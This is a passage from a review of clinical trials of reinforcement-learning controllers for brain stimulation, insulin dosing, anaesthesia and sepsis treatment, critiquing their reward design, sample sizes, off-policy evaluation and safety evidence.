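The researchers did not consider the system ready for general use because it couldn't handle a long loss of the BIS signal. They also pointed out that nobody had linked particular values of these accuracy measures to better outcomes for patients. Time outside the band is therefore a measure of control and only an indirect measure of harm.

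### Stimulators for Parkinson's disease

A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes to reduce symptoms such as tremor and slow movement. Clinicians usually choose one fixed strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested RL policies that vary the strength. They tested them on four patients at Duke University, all with a Medtronic research implant.

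Every two seconds the policy receives the last ten readings of beta activity, a brain rhythm that is often stronger when symptoms are worse. It then sets the strength, a, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the clinician's usual setting. The reward is:

- −0.3a if beta activity is then below a threshold;
- −1 − 0.3a if it is not.

Over a single step, the reward favours full stimulation over none only if full stimulation lowers the chance of high beta activity by at least 30 percentage points. Some patients might want stimulation for a smaller benefit. The reward also leaves out tremor, hand speed and the patient's own rating, because the researchers had only one overall figure for each per session. They used those figures to judge the policies afterwards.

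The policy can't make stimulation stronger than the level clinicians have already chosen for the patient, so the main danger is stimulation that is too weak. In two of the four patients, strong tremor returned within seconds when stimulation was weak.

The algorithm learned offline between monthly visits, but its first data came from experiments in which the researchers gave patients random strengths, between a minimum chosen for safety and the usual setting. Later they added data from the learned policies, retrained the algorithm, and tested two to four policies at the next visit. Clinicians were present, and the limits were narrow enough to make this slow trial and error acceptable.

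Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes, with a session of ordinary continuous stimulation between any two RL sessions. In total, the four patients received about 15 hours of RL control and 8 hours of continuous stimulation. The RL policies used 20–55% less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation, a statistically significant reduction in every patient. Beta activity, tremor, hand speed and patient ratings did not differ significantly in most comparisons.

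Gao and colleagues conclude that RL was "non-inferior", but they used a test for a difference, and failing to find one doesn't show that the treatments are equally good. One patient spent 80 minutes under the full-sized policy, which is between four and 16 sessions, and a moderate increase in tremor could easily go undetected in so few. A proper non-inferiority test would define the largest acceptable worsening in advance and then check whether the data rule out anything greater.

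Alternating the sessions, as in the cooling trials, was still a good design. Most of the measures became significantly worse during short sessions with stimulation off, so those measures could detect a complete loss of treatment.

The paper gives no count of adverse events and describes no explanations of the policy's choices. The sessions also provide little evidence about use in daily life. The policy ran on a tablet computer, and the whole system lasted less than four hours on a charge. To reduce the computing, the researchers trained a smaller network to copy the policy, which cut the multiplications per decision from about 124,000 to about 400. They say running times must fall further before an implant could run the policy itself.

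### Insulin for hospital patients

The longest trial tested an advisory system called RL-DITR. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built it from the records of 12,981 patients at two hospitals in Shanghai. One neural network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would change. Another learned to choose insulin doses, partly by trial and error on the first network and partly by imitating doctors' past doses. Imitating doctors is a sensible restraint, but it makes it hard to tell what RL added.

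The restraint matters because the rest of the training was rough. The glucose predictions were wrong by an average of 38 mg/dL, so a patient predicted to be at a safe 100 could plausibly be at 62. The reward is −1 for any reading below 70 mg/dL, which means a reading of 69 is penalized as much as one of 40, and neither is penalized more than a very high reading. A policy trained on this reward alone would not learn to prefer a mild low to a life-threatening one.

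Before the trial, a panel of three specialists chose doses for 40 past patients, and the researchers measured how far doses chosen by RL-DITR and by doctors differed from the panel's. The average difference was 1.18 units for RL-DITR, 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. The test measured only agreement with experts, and nobody received these doses.

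The researchers next connected the system to a hospital's records and had doctors judge 40 plans for 20 current patients, then repeat the review at least two weeks later. The doctors adopted 77.5% of the plans in the second review, more than in the first. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. Their description implies that both reviews covered the same plans. If so, the advice had not improved, and the increase could equally be the start of automation bias.

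The main trial, in 2022, involved 16 patients for up to five days. The system proposed doses and a doctor confirmed or rejected them twice a day. Doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose in blood tests | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Sensor readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Sensor readings above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |
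| Sensor readings below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose improved a great deal, and time in the low range did not increase, staying well within the usual 4% target. But every patient received the system's advice, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of being in hospital, with standard meals and doctors adjusting treatment twice a day. To decide how many patients they needed, the researchers appear to have assumed that ordinary adjustments by clinicians would lower average glucose by 45 mg/dL, the same amount it fell in the trial.

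None of the 16 patients had a severe low, which the trial defined as a blood glucose reading below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help. This definition is much less sensitive than the 54 mg/dL level that diabetes associations want trials to report. Even for severe lows, a trial this small with no cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 17% of patients.

As at the coal plants, human checks may have made the policy look safer than it is. Doctors rejected about one in ten recommendations, and the paper doesn't report what effects those doses would likely have had.

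Doctors received a report with each recommendation and rated the interface 4.57 out of 5 for being understandable. The rating shows that they could use the interface, but the researchers did not test whether the reports accurately reflected how the system reached its recommendations. Patients at home would also be a harder test because they exercise and choose their own meals.

### Automated devices that do not learn

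Patients have used automatic devices far more than these trials suggest, but very little of that use has involved RL. Most automated insulin pumps use conventional controllers. Years of safe use are evidence that those controllers are safe, but don't show that a neural network trained by RL would be safe in the same pump.

Automated anaesthesia is also easy to mistake for learned control. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes CLADS, a system that also uses the BIS to control propofol. Its rule comes from standard data on how infusion rates affect the BIS, with corrections for known delays. In a small comparison, 22 patients under CLADS had steadier anaesthesia and less hypotension than 22 whose doses anaesthetists set by hand. In a randomised trial of 242 patients, cited in the liver-surgery review, CLADS kept the BIS within 10 points of target for considerably longer than manual control did.

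Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomised another 180 surgical patients. Their system combined feedback from the BIS with target-controlled infusion, which calculates the infusion needed to reach a chosen drug concentration. These trials are good evidence for closed-loop anaesthesia. They also mean that RL would have to outperform an existing controller as well as a person adjusting the pump.

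Changing the fixed rules in a heart device can greatly affect patients. AbuBaha and colleagues describe a trial of 1,500 patients with implanted defibrillators. Some devices waited longer before treating a fast heartbeat, and others treated only faster heartbeats. Either change cut the share of patients who received unnecessary treatment from 20% to about 4%, and treating only faster heartbeats also cut the risk of death by 55%. In another trial, of 1,902 patients, a longer detection period reduced inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, without more deaths or fainting.

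The researchers changed only a threshold or a delay, and they compared large groups of patients. They also measured harm better than the RL trials did, by counting shocks and deaths over months or years.

None of the three RL systems was an approved product. Gao and colleagues needed special permission from the FDA to use their research implant, and the other two projects described their results as preliminary. AbuBaha and colleagues cite computational studies of RL in heart devices. A product labelled "adaptive" or "closed-loop" doesn't necessarily use RL. For example, the adaptive brain stimulator from Medtronic that the FDA approved in 2025 adjusts its strength when a brain signal crosses set thresholds.

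### What past records can show

Testing every candidate policy on patients would be dangerous, so developers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from records of treatments that doctors chose. AbuBaha and colleagues recommend it for heart rhythm devices. It is a reasonable way to discard bad policies, but it can't establish what a new policy would do to new patients.

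Wang and colleagues used a version called weighted importance sampling. It gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have done. For a patient with T decisions, the weight is:

w = [ π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁) ] × … × [ π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T) ]

Here π_new is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose in the recorded state, and π_old is the probability that the doctors would choose it. The estimate is the weighted average of the rewards observed in the patients.

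This works for a few decisions, but matching records soon run out. Suppose the new policy always gives one particular dose, which doctors gave half the time. After a week of twice-daily doses, or 14 decisions, only one record in 16,384 would match throughout. A database of 12,981 patients would contain, on average, less than one such record. Real policies are usually less rigid, so more patients contribute to the estimate, but a few can still dominate it. If one patient in 100 carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the estimate is about as reliable as one from four patients.

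Missing information is harder to correct. Wang and colleagues found that patients whose doses were close to the system's recommendations had better glucose control. That may be because the recommendations were good. It could also happen if the choice of dose made no difference at all, as in this invented example:

| Patients | Received a dose close to the policy's | Received a different dose | In range, whatever the dose |
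|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with stable glucose | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 with unstable glucose | 30 | 70 | 50% |

Among the 120 patients whose dose matched the policy's, 80% would be in range, compared with 55% of the other 80 patients. The policy looks beneficial only because doctors tend to agree with it about patients who are easy to treat. Researchers can adjust for stability if the records contain it, but not for a doctor's unrecorded observation that a patient had stopped eating, which would affect both the dose and the result.

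*Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) lists such incomplete observation among the main statistical obstacles to using RL outside simulators, along with changes that the policy itself causes. For example, if the policy gives larger insulin doses in the morning, patients reach lunch in conditions that are rare in the old records, so the records are of little use in deciding what to do next.

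The alternative is to build a model of the patient from the records and run the new policy on it. Gao and colleagues did this for each of their four patients and compared the estimates for six policies per patient with results from the clinic. Their model generally ranked the policies more accurately than importance sampling did. This check against real treatment is unusually good evidence for an off-policy method. But their data included randomly chosen strengths for the same patient, across most of the range that the policies could use. Doctors don't prescribe insulin at random, so an insulin model has to extrapolate to doses that no similar patient received.

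### Counting hazards in the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used past records to assess the AI Clinician, the sepsis system from the prescribing experiment. With help from clinical experts, they defined four scenarios in which a dose of fluid or vasopressor would be clearly wrong for the patient's condition, then counted how often the policy recommended such doses and how often doctors gave them. The policy recommended fewer hazardous doses than the doctors gave in three scenarios, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then added the hazards to the reward and retrained the policy, which made it safer without reducing its estimated performance.

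When a hazard depends only on the patient's current condition and the proposed dose, researchers can count it from records without predicting what the dose would do. Clinicians can also read and dispute the four definitions, which a single estimate of survival doesn't allow.

The count covers only patient conditions that arose under the doctors' treatment. If the policy had chosen the earlier doses, some patients would have reached different conditions, where it might have made more hazardous choices or fewer. A dose outside the four scenarios can also be harmful. The retrained policy can still choose a hazardous dose because the penalty is only a soft constraint. Since the hazards are already written down, a shield could block those doses.

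### Newer work and the results side by side

More recent studies have produced many policies but added little evidence from treating patients. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three RL controllers for propofol from 2023 to 2025, all tested in simulation. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) aimed to develop an insulin policy from glucose-monitor data. VentAI, an RL policy for mechanical ventilation published in 2021, was trained and evaluated on intensive-care records.

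The propofol figure in the table comes from the individual results. The table includes the AI Clinician for comparison, although its safety assessment involved no treatment.

| Device or treatment | Level of use | Patients | Duration | Violation or harm measure | Explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol infusion | Supervised closed loop | 15 healthy volunteers | About an hour each | BIS more than 5 points from target for a median of 24% of the time | None described |
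| Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | Supervised closed loop | 4 | Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, about 15 hours in total under RL | Symptoms mostly not significantly different from continuous stimulation; no count of adverse events | None described |
| Insulin, first hospital use | Advisory | 20 | 40 plans, reviewed twice | Doctors' ratings of safety | Recommendation report |
| Insulin, main trial | Advisory | 16 | Up to 5 days | 1.3% of readings below 70 mg/dL in the last 24 hours; no severe lows | Recommendation report, with no test of fidelity |
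| AI Clinician for sepsis, safety assessment | Past records only | None treated | Not applicable | Hazardous doses in four defined scenarios, compared with doctors | Not part of the assessment |
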